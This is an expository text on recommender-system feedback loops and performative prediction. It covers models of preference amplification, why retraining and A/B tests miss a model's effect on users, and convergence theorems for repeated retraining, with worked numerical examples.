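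If an item has a score of 0.5 and a user has $\gamma = 0.5$, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is about 79%. The item gets more likes than predicted, so the system raises the score, and the true chance again exceeds the new prediction. At a score of −0.5, the system predicts 38% and the true chance is about 21%, so the score keeps falling.

The main theorem requires that the items vary in every feature (formally, that the matrix $XX^\top$ built from their feature vectors has full rank). Then the only resting point is $u = 0$, where the user is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the length of $u$ grows with every expected update, so the system never settles.

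Kalimeris and colleagues also claim that if the features are uncorrelated, so that $XX^\top$ is the identity matrix, every nonzero score moves further from zero at each step. The proof has a gap because it also assumes that $X^\top X$ is an identity matrix, which follows only when the number of items equals the number of features. With more items, showing one item often can turn $u$ toward it and lower the score of a different item that the user liked slightly.

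In their simulations with 15 features, the scores did separate on average. The simulations used 100,000 invented items, films from MovieLens and songs from Yahoo. Starting tastes came from the 50 most active raters in each dataset. In every case, the length of $u$ grew, and the average predicted chance of a like moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest. A higher $\beta$ concentrated the recommendations on items similar to the user's first favourites, and a higher $\gamma$ made tastes move faster.

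In one simulation, a small share of the items represented objectionable content. The system became increasingly likely to show these items to users who already leaned towards them, even when they made up only 0.1% of all items. Ordinary items with similar features served as intermediate steps towards them.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that in this model the system's estimate directly affects the user's true preferences, which may get the causal order wrong. The formula does tie the user's chance of liking any item to the system's current score for it, even if the user has never seen the item. This also weakens the case for updating $u$ more slowly, one of the remedies that Kalimeris and colleagues tested in simulation. If tastes follow the estimate by assumption, updating the estimate more slowly is bound to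 make tastes change more slowly.

### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. It included users if a classifier labeled more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week as borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. The treatment and control groups had about 37,000 users each. For users in the treatment group, the system multiplied the scores of borderline nudity videos by 0.1.

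The treated users saw less and less of this content compared with the control group, and their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. So Facebook could cut their exposure to it without losing engagement, at least for three weeks.

The experiment measured what people saw and how much they interacted, not whether recommendations had amplified their preferences. Lower scores would reduce exposure even if tastes never changed. Interactions could have risen because these users had never much wanted the videos, or because they had grown tired of them. To test for a change in taste, the researchers could have restored the normal scores after three weeks, shown both groups the same videos and compared their responses.

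### Models in which preferences settle

Preferences can move to extremes even on a limited scale. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a model in which opinions range from 0 to 1 and recommendations reinforce them. Users who start out slightly more interested than the rest move towards 1, and the others move towards 0. To counter this, the researchers suggest occasionally recommending content that differs from the user's current opinion.

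Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give all preference vectors the same length, so that a taste can change direction but not grow without limit. After a user with preferences $p_t$ consumes an item $q$, the new preference vector is

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q,$$

scaled back to length 1. The vector turns towards $q$ if the user liked the item and away from it otherwise. If the platform keeps showing one item that the user likes, the tangent of the angle between taste and item shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ each time. With $\eta = 0.1$, an angle of 60° falls to about 14° after 20 showings.

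The user's taste therefore converges on the recommended item instead of growing without bound. In practice this is closer to Jiang's model than it sounds, because the user's liking for the repeated item still rises to the highest value the model allows. Dean and Morgenstern point out that this makes the platform's job almost trivial, since any item the user likes a little will become a favourite if the platform repeats it. If the platform shows each user the item nearest their taste, people with similar but distinct tastes end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

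In this model, a platform can keep a user's taste near its starting point by mixing items. For instance, it could choose at random between two items that lie 30° to either side of the user's taste, so that the sideways pulls cancel out on average. The proof assumes that users become less impressionable over time. The platform must also know the user's original taste, which it has to learn by showing items that may change that taste.

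Adding a pull back towards the original taste changes the result more. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, describe an opinion between −1 and 1. When the user clicks on a recommendation $u$, the new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion $x_0$, the latest opinion and the recommendation:

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u.$$

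In this model, the opinion of a user who always clicks on the same recommendation settles at $\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u$, where $\eta = \alpha/(1-\beta)$. Suppose someone starts out firmly against a proposal ($x_0 = -1$) and keeps reading articles in favour of it ($u = 1$). With $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$, this person ends up at about 0.14, slightly in favour. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, they end up at about −0.43, still against it but less firmly. Users who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion. Those who cut back only when they notice their opinion drifting keep the drift within the limit they have set.

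Interest can also return to its starting level all at once. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added random noise to Jiang's model and found that interest still grew without limit. Giving the user a small chance at each step of losing interest and starting afresh was enough to limit it. With an average change of 0.005 per step, their formula limits interest to about 0.5 on average if a full reset happens once in 100 steps, and to about 50 if it happens once in 10,000. At 50 a click is practically certain, so very rare resets make no visible difference.

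Other people can also counteract a recommender's influence. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), a recommender that only maximizes satisfaction steadily draws each user towards one creator's content, but strong enough social ties can offset this. Polarization also depends on how open people are to opposing evidence. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) modelled people who read mixed evidence as support for what they already believe. Depending on the strength of this bias, the group polarized, kept disagreeing or reached consensus. Without the bias, a tendency to associate with similar people was not enough to polarize the group.

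The platform's objective can also limit how far recommendations move opinions. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) considers a platform whose objective rewards engagement but penalizes polarization and any shift from the opinions people would hold without the platform. If the reward for engagement is too large relative to these penalties, the platform's best policy may no longer keep opinions stable, or there may be no best policy.

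The laboratory results that Curmei and colleagues review are mixed on which of these assumptions fits real people. In one experiment, each additional exposure to pictures of an invented product raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, or by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. The first result suggests a positive $k$ in Jiang's linear formula, and the second a negative one. All these exposures were short, so they are weak evidence about the effects of using an app for months.

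Curmei and colleagues modeled three such effects: growing to like what is familiar, responding to pleasant or unpleasant surprises, and returning to a baseline. Preferences stay bounded under each effect and any combination of them. They consider it implausible that people's interest would grow without limit. This objection applies only partly to the model by Jiang and colleagues, because unlimited interest on their scale just means that the chance of a click approaches 100%, though few people click on every gardening post they see, year after year.

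### What a change in clicks can mean

All these models treat preference as a number inside the user, but a platform records only behaviour. Jiang and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their work, because interest is hidden and studying it requires a good proxy. In its summary of the amplification study, Facebook asks what happens when a system amplifies interactions that "do not necessarily capture the user's true preferences".

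Users' clicks can change while their tastes stay the same. A user who clicks more gardening posts than last month may have got used to tapping whatever comes first. She may have learned that the posts are better than she expected, without any change in her taste. Or the selection of posts she is shown may have changed.

Varied consumption doesn't show that a recommender has left users' tastes unchanged. Curmei and colleagues simulated users who come to like what they see. They tested a recommender that offered only items in the direction its estimate of the user's taste had just moved. By keeping the user's preferences changing, it achieved both higher engagement and more diverse consumption than the rule that offers the best trade-off between the two for users with fixed tastes.

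In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had paid online participants read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate their enjoyment of each on a 9-point scale. They randomly assigned 40 participants to read the series in rotation and 38 to read one whole series after another. If enjoyment didn't depend on what people had just read, the two groups' average ratings should have been about the same.

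For three of the five series, the averages differed by more than chance would readily explain. The largest difference was 0.57 points, in favour of rotation. For every series, people who read comics less than daily preferred rotation, by up to 1.5 points, while daily readers preferred blocks, by up to 0.7. The stated margins of error are probably too small, because they were calculated as if each person's ten ratings of a series came from different people.

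This is evidence that earlier recommendations affect how much people enjoy later ones, but not that they cause a lasting change in what people want. The session took less than half an hour, and boredom, an acquired taste or tiredness towards the end could all have contributed to the effect.

A study of lasting change would need several comparisons. Suppose a platform picks 2,000 users at random and shows half of them twice as many gardening posts for eight weeks, after which this half clicks more on gardening. Researchers could then show both groups the same list of posts in the same order. They could also have both groups choose something outside the app, such as a free magazine. Finally, they could let the group that didn't get the extra posts try some of them, then repeat the first test.

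| Why the first group clicks more | Same list for both groups | Choice outside the app | Same list, after the second group has tried the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed offers more or better gardening posts | Gap closes | No gap | No gap |
| Habit of tapping gardening posts | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Discovery that the posts are good | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |
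| Greater desire for gardening | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |

Real results would be less clear, since several of these causes can operate at once. Researchers would need to repeat the tests some weeks after the feeds return to normal, because boredom and passing enthusiasm fade. They would also need to follow up with people who stopped using the app.

Discovery and desire are the hardest to tell apart. Trying the posts is itself exposure, so it may create a new taste in the second group as well as help them discover an existing one. Limiting them to a few posts reduces this problem but may not be enough for them to find out what they like. For some things, such as jazz or olives, it isn't clear that discovering a taste differs from acquiring one.

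## Why each round of training looks correct

Engineers can train a click predictor without knowing why anyone clicks. Each round of retraining can meet every standard of supervised learning while the rounds together shift users' behaviour in a direction nobody chose. This can happen because the expected loss $R(\theta)$ is defined on the assumption that the log comes from one fixed distribution $P$, whichever model the platform deploys.

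Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, let the distribution depend on the model instead. Their distribution map assigns to each choice of parameters $\theta$ the distribution $D(\theta)$ of users, items and clicks that results from deploying that model. The expected loss after deployment, which they call the performative risk, is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

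The parameters now appear twice, in the loss and in the distribution. Changing them changes both the predictions and the clicks that the predictions have to match.

The map is causal, in that $D(\theta)$ is the data a platform would get if it deployed $\theta$. It is also a simplification, because it assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This leaves out seasonal changes and any tastes that users carry over from last year's feed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, describes later versions of the theory in which the data can also change over time.

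When engineers retrain, they take the data produced under the current model $\theta_t$ and look for

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

During this search $D(\theta_t)$ stays the same, so they judge every candidate by the clicks that the old model helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. If models had no effect on the data, a stable model would also be optimal. Otherwise the two can differ, and retraining stops changing the model only when the model is stable.

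### The term that training leaves out

Write $L(\theta, \varphi)$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ on data produced under model $\varphi$. The performative risk is $L(\theta,\theta)$, and its slope has two parts:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PR}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\Big|_{\varphi=\theta}}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi}\Big|_{\varphi=\theta}}_{\text{shift}}.$$

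The fit term is the change in loss if the predictions changed but the clicks did not. Engineers can estimate it by averaging over the log. The shift term is the change in loss if the clicks responded to a new model while the predictions stayed fixed. To calculate it, engineers would need to know how $D$ varies with $\theta$, but a log gathered under a single model contains only one value of $D$.

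*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) points out that gradient training on fresh data uses only the fit term. Full retraining also stops when the fit term reaches zero. The shift term may still be large at that point, so a different model could have a lower loss after deployment. At the optimal model, the two terms usually cancel without either being zero, so an engineer who looked only at the fit term would conclude that the model needed more training.

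Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name the two ways a platform can lower its performative risk. Learning means predicting users' present behaviour more accurately, and steering means moving users towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Read as a recommender, the example has users who lean towards gardening ($x = 1$) or away from it ($x = -1$). The chance that a user clicks a gardening post is

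$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x,$$

where $\mu$ is the leaning that users bring with them and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's effect. That effect might arise because a high prediction puts the post at the top of the page. The model predicts $f_\theta(x) = \tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the loss is the squared error $(y - f_\theta(x))^2$, which keeps the algebra short.

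With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best fit to data produced under $\theta_t$ is $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_t$. Suppose the platform starts with a model that predicts 50% for everyone ($\theta = 0$) and retrains repeatedly.

| Deployed $\theta$ | Predicted clicks, $x=1$ | Actual clicks, $x=1$ | Loss after deployment | $\theta$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 | 0.2 |
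| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 | 0.248 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 0.1877 | 0.2496 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 0.267 |

In each round, the engineers find slightly more clicks than the model predicted, raise the estimate, and get a lower loss. The estimates approach 0.25, where the predicted click rate matches the actual one. But if the predictions had no effect, 70% of these users would click, so the model's predictions cause the other five percentage points.

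The general formulas are $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ for the stable model and $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for the optimal one. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the example to loan repayments and gives the losses as $\tfrac14 - \mu^2/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ and $\tfrac14 - \mu^2/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

The optimal model overstates the chance of a click by 6.7 percentage points, yet its loss is lower than the stable model's. For a true click probability $p$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$ plus the square of the gap between prediction and truth. The stable model has no gap, so its loss is 0.1875. The optimal model's loss is 0.1789 + 0.0044 = 0.1833. Its overstatement adds a little error, but it also pushes clicks closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

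Engineers would reject the optimal model after ordinary testing, because its loss on the stable model's log is 0.1944, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. If they deployed it anyway, the next retraining would return 0.267, and later rounds would move the model back towards 0.25. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that an optimal model need not be the best fit to the data it generates.

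A stable model is calibrated to people it has already influenced. Perdomo and colleagues present this as a virtue, because the model's predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. This is useful to a bank that needs to know how many borrowers will default at the interest rates it charges. But a platform can't learn from this calibration what its users would have done under another model.

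Including the model's effect in the loss doesn't protect users from that effect either. Users who lean towards gardening click 70% of the time with no effect, 75% under the stable model and 76.7% under the optimal one. For users who lean away from it, the figures are 30%, 25% and 23.3%. The optimal model drives the two groups further apart because the loss measures how predictable people are, not whether they are better off. Minimizing this loss would therefore favor models that make users more predictable by changing them.

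Some predictions make themselves less likely to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which leads drivers to take it and fill it with cars. With $\varepsilon = -0.2$ in the coin example, the stable model has $\theta = 0.167$ and the optimal one has $\theta = 0.143$. The optimal model now makes weaker predictions than the stable one, because strong predictions would push the outcome towards fifty-fifty.

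The coin's two models differ in loss by only about 2%, but the gap can be much larger. Izzo and colleagues consider a loss of $z\theta$, where $z$ is random with mean $a_1\theta + a_0$. If gradient training on fresh data converges, it reaches $-a_0/a_1$, twice the optimal value. The loss there is zero, no better than that of a model with $\theta = 0$.

### Why the usual checks can pass

Testing on held-back examples reveals whether a model has memorized its training data. But those examples come from the same log, and therefore from the same $D(\theta_t)$, so they also reflect the deployed model's effects on users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because its data contain no evidence against it. Unlike the bias towards old models in offline tests, this problem would remain even if the log recorded every user's response to every item.

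Testing on later data is stricter, but it can mislead in the other direction. In the coin example, the model with $\theta = 0.2$ has an expected loss of 0.21 on its training data and 0.194 once deployed. The loss fell because users had become easier to predict, but an engineer would take the drop as good news.

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Of the posts to which a model gives a 75% chance of a click, about 75% should get one. The stable model is perfectly calibrated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a medical model can harm a group of patients while still separating high-risk from low-risk patients well. For example, a prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look correct.

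The same paper proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the data distribution. This suggests that comparing users with and without the model would be a better test. The stable model's prediction of 75% is right for users exposed to it but wrong for the others, of whom 70% click, so the comparison would expose the model's effect. But a recommender that has run for years seldom has a group of users it has never influenced.

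Many companies also run drift alarms, which compare recent data with older data and alert engineers when the distribution changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) observes that most definitions of drift refer only to a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, without specifying which part of the process behind the data changed. An alarm based on such a definition can't distinguish changes in users caused by the season from those caused by the model. Near a stable point, it may not go off at all, because the data changes so little between rounds. In the coin example, the click rate moves by four points after the first retraining, 0.8 after the second and less than 0.2 after the third.

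*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for drift that a model causes. The detector replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern of labels, swaps the labels at regular intervals, and checks whether some kinds of example become more or less common in step with the swaps. In simulations it usually found strong effects, but it tended to miss weak ones when the intervals were short. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no effect. A recommender could use this method only by giving some users deliberately arbitrary predictions, and the detector would be less sensitive if only a small share of users received them.

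A/B tests randomly assign users to an old or a new algorithm and compare the results. But random assignment doesn't fully separate the two algorithms, because both often train on one shared log and so learn from clicks that the other produced. According to *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023), the distribution of the pooled data differs from what either algorithm would produce alone.

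Brennan, Lin and colleagues looked for this effect on a large recommender in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The platform assigned whole countries to treatment or control and showed more recently published content in the treated ones. Users in control countries also engaged more with recent content, and the increase was larger in countries where viewing habits were normally similar to those in treated countries. The researchers conclude that data from treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere. They acknowledge that the evidence is not fully rigorous because it relies on a correlation between countries before and during the experiment.

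Shared data can even make the worse algorithm score higher in an A/B test. The greedy ranker always shows the item with the higher estimate, so it never returns to item A after a bad start. If 20% of the people who see A click it, and 10% of those who see B click it, the greedy ranker running alone gets clicks from 10% of users. An exploring ranker, which shows the item with the lower estimate one time in ten, collects enough data on A to correct its estimate and settles at 19%. In an A/B test with a shared log, the greedy ranker also trains on the exploring ranker's data, so it shows A and gets 20%, while the exploring ranker still gets 19%. The platform would pick the greedy ranker and stop testing new items.

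Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove a general version of this result. When the worse algorithm underperforms because it explores too little, the test favors it over the better one. The true difference between them grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the measured difference grows only with the logarithm of that number. When the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still favors the better one. These results concern simple bandit algorithms, so a commercial recommender may not clearly fit either case.

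Giving each algorithm its own log stops them from sharing data but leaves each with less of it, which may harm one more than the other. Even with separate logs, a two-week test can't detect that users will grow tired of a feed in three months, or that some will gradually leave, as in Ma's model.

Even a long test with separate logs measures only the difference between two algorithms. If both increase users' interest in gardening by the same amount, the difference is zero. To measure the full effect of recommendations, a platform would need a group of users who get none, or who get them from a system that doesn't learn from clicks.

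### One log, two histories

Suppose a platform has four months of records on users who lean towards gardening. The records contain the numbers from the coin example, and the platform retrains its recommender once a month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks (in the log) | 50% | 70% | 74% | 74.8% |
| Actual clicks (in the log) | 70% | 74% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
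| Clicks without the model, if users liked this anyway | 70% | 74% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Clicks without the model, if the system made them like it | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In one history, people become more interested in gardening when spring arrives, and the predictions don't affect anyone. Each new model matches the previous month's clicks, so it lags slightly behind a real trend. In the other history, the users' own inclination stays at 70%, and the system's rising predictions cause the rest of the increase.

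The two histories produce identical logs. They differ only in what would have happened without the model, which the log doesn't contain. Recording more users would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which history happened. Even the second history wouldn't prove that tastes changed, since better placement or habit could also raise clicks.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations imply the same data, so we can't tell which is correct, however much of that data we collect. At the stable model, a log from the coin example shows only that $\mu + 0.25\,\varepsilon = 0.25$. This holds if $\mu = 0.25$ and the model has no effect, but also if $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, or if $\mu = 0.175$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

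Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem arises whenever a model's inputs fix its predictions. Each kind of user then appears in the log with only one prediction, so nobody can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the user's characteristics. The same difficulty arises in a regression when two inputs always move together. In a test of this situation with partly simulated census data, giving a new model the old predictions as an extra input made its forecasts worse.

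They also give three cases in which the effect can be recovered. In the simplest, the predictions include some randomness, so similar users receive different ones. In the second, the model is more complex than the real relationship between users' characteristics and outcomes. In the third, the model's predictions jump at a threshold while users on either side are nearly alike. The second and third cases also require that the effects of characteristics and predictions simply add together. In all three, the platform must have recorded the predictions, and the set of users must not depend on the model, so the method doesn't cover people who leave because of bad recommendations.

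Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate true tastes from the recommender's influence using only a table of ratings. They write the observed ratings as a sum,

$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{recom}},$$

and say that recovering the true part is impossible without strong modelling assumptions. They assume that the system recommends items similar to those a user has already rated, that users accept recommendations with a constant probability, and that each user's average rating hardly changes. They also assume that the recommender's influence is limited. Given all this, they can calculate the true ratings up to a scaling factor.

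Their score for the recommender's influence was 0.38 for the largest MovieLens dataset and 0.27 for Netflix. The score was higher where the researchers knew the influence was stronger, at 0.15 for a music dataset with strong feedback and 0.11 for a version with weak feedback. But the calculation assumes that the recommender has not come to dominate the ratings, so the score can't rule out that it has.

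### Why retraining more often does not help

When users keep changing, a platform can retrain more often, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the standard response to every kind of distribution shift. This is the right response in the first history above, as it is for any seasonal change. In the second, it only brings the platform to 75% sooner, provided that users don't react so strongly that the sequence never settles. This is because, as Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain, engineers who retrain receive data that have already shifted but don't learn how the data would shift again under the next model.

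Frequent retraining can also make the effect harder to notice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the extra error when engineers fit a model to data collected under one deployed model and test it under another. If each prediction changes the outcome by $\alpha$ times its value, the extra squared error is $\alpha^2 d^2$, where $d$ is the typical difference between the two deployed models' predictions.

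Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and a platform raises its predictions for some users by 30 points. Those users' click rate rises by six points whether the platform does this in one update or in 30 daily updates of one point each. The extra error is 0.0036 with a single update, but only 0.000004 on any one day with daily updates, which is too small for any team to investigate.

Engineers have to vary the model on purpose to estimate the missing shift term. Izzo and colleagues compare data from successive versions of a model, which works if nothing else changed between them. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) instead collects data under slightly altered copies of the current model. In the coin example, a platform could deploy $\theta = 0.24$ to some users and $\theta = 0.26$ to others. Their click rates would be 74.8% and 75.2%, and dividing the 0.004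 difference in click rate by the 0.02 difference in $\theta$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The platform would need about 184,000 exposures per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and a large platform collects that many very quickly. But the coin responds to a new model immediately. If users take six months to respond, the platform has to keep both versions unchanged for that long, and a company that updates its model every day replaces each version well before then.

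## What repeated retraining leads to

In the coin example, each retraining changed the model only a fifth as much as the one before, so the loop soon settled. It would not have settled if users had responded strongly enough to the predictions. In a case adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose a platform predicts that people will watch a video for $\theta_t$ minutes. They watch for one minute plus $\varepsilon$ times the prediction, because a high prediction gets the video a better place in the feed. A negative $\varepsilon$ would mean that people watch less when a video is more prominent. Engineers who minimize squared error set the next prediction to the average watch time they just observed, so $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$.

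| $\varepsilon$ | Predictions in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Swings, then settles at 0.67 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows by a minute each round |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows faster and faster |

Each change in the prediction is $\varepsilon$ times the previous change, so the loop settles only when $\varepsilon$ lies between −1 and 1. On a real platform, the growth would stop at the length of the video, but the prediction would then reflect the video's length rather than its appeal.

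### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result for models with many parameters. It uses three constants:

- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data move when the model changes: $W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the examples in one distribution to turn it into the other. For a recommender, $\varepsilon$ is large if a small change in the model greatly changes who visits and what they click.
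- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. It is small when the log barely distinguishes one model from another, for instance because few users have seen some kinds of item.
- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. It is large if slightly different clicks would pull the parameters hard in a new direction.

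If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|.$$

The proof tracks the difference between two deployed models through one round of retraining. If the models differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. This changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$, which moves the best fit by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds, or about nine weeks of daily retraining.

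With squared error in the video example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the theorem requires $\varepsilon < 1$, which matches the table. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. If the loss is a straight line, the best fit always lies at one end of the allowed range, and the model can jump from end to end even when its effect on the data is tiny. A loss with a sharp kink can also keep the model swinging between two values.

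A stable model may not exist if outcomes change abruptly with the model's predictions. Suppose a travel app recommends a beach whenever it predicts that the beach will be less than half full. The beach fills up if the app recommends it and stays empty otherwise. Each time the model is retrained, it switches between predicting an empty beach and a full one, and it is always wrong. Always predicting that the beach will be half full would give a quarter of the squared error.

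Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the opposite case to economists of the 1950s, who proved that if a bounded outcome depends continuously on the published prediction, some prediction must come true. But retraining may not reach that prediction. In the video example with $\varepsilon = -1$, a prediction of half a minute would come true, but retraining that starts at 0 never reaches it.

### How far the guarantee reaches

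The theorem gives a worst-case limit, and loops that exceed it may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who then change details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. With their constants, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.027. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) adapted the simulation and found that retraining still settled at $\varepsilon = 25$, though more slowly than the model's accuracy improved.

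Most modern recommenders don't meet the theorem's conditions because they use neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the parameters. The main theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for finite logs, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each example. With ten measurements, the platform would need about 1,000 times as much data to halve the remaining error. That amount is sufficient, and a real system may need far less, but the theorem offers little practical assurance to a platform that records hundreds of measurements for each exposure.

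Many recommenders also update in small steps instead of refitting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that training on one example at a time reaches the stable model under the same limit, $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Deploying after every step works well when the model's effect on the data is weak, but when the effect is stronger, the loop converges faster if more data is collected between deployments.

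Taking smaller steps at each retraining can stop an oscillation but not runaway growth. In the video example with $\varepsilon = -1$, moving the prediction halfway to the new average takes it from 0 to the stable value of 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, half steps only slow the growth.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the original analysis doesn't cover cases where predictions strongly affect the data, even when the data respond continuously. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that the influence doesn't have to be weak if the learner chooses at random among a small number of models. The travel app, for example, could predict 49% on a random half of days and 50% on the others. The beach would be full half the time, and no single prediction would fit the resulting data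 noticeably better.

### A signal that outlasts strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, also addresses strong feedback, but follows the model's predictions instead of its parameters. He assumes that part of each outcome doesn't depend on the model. For a video, this stable signal $f^*(x)$ might be its quality. If $f(x)$ is the deployed model's predicted watch time, the average watch time is

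$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. (This $\beta$ is not the smoothness constant of the earlier theorem.)

Hardt then adds a penalty on large predictions to the squared error. For a given kind of user and video with average watch time $m$, training picks the prediction $a$ that minimizes $(a-m)^2 + \delta a^2$. The minimum is at $a = m/(1+\delta)$, so each round of retraining gives

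$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Engineers usually add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it acts as a brake, because it shrinks every prediction before users respond to it. Setting $f_{t+1} = f_t$ gives the point where the loop can rest:

$$f_\delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so the loop settles when $\beta$ lies between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$. A large enough penalty therefore makes the loop settle however strong the feedback is.

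Take a video with $f^* = 10$ minutes, a signal strength of $\alpha = 0.2$ and a first prediction of 0.

| | $\beta = 0.9$, no penalty | $\beta = 1.1$, no penalty | $\beta = 1.1$, $\delta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| After 10 rounds | 13.0 | 31.9 | 8.1 |
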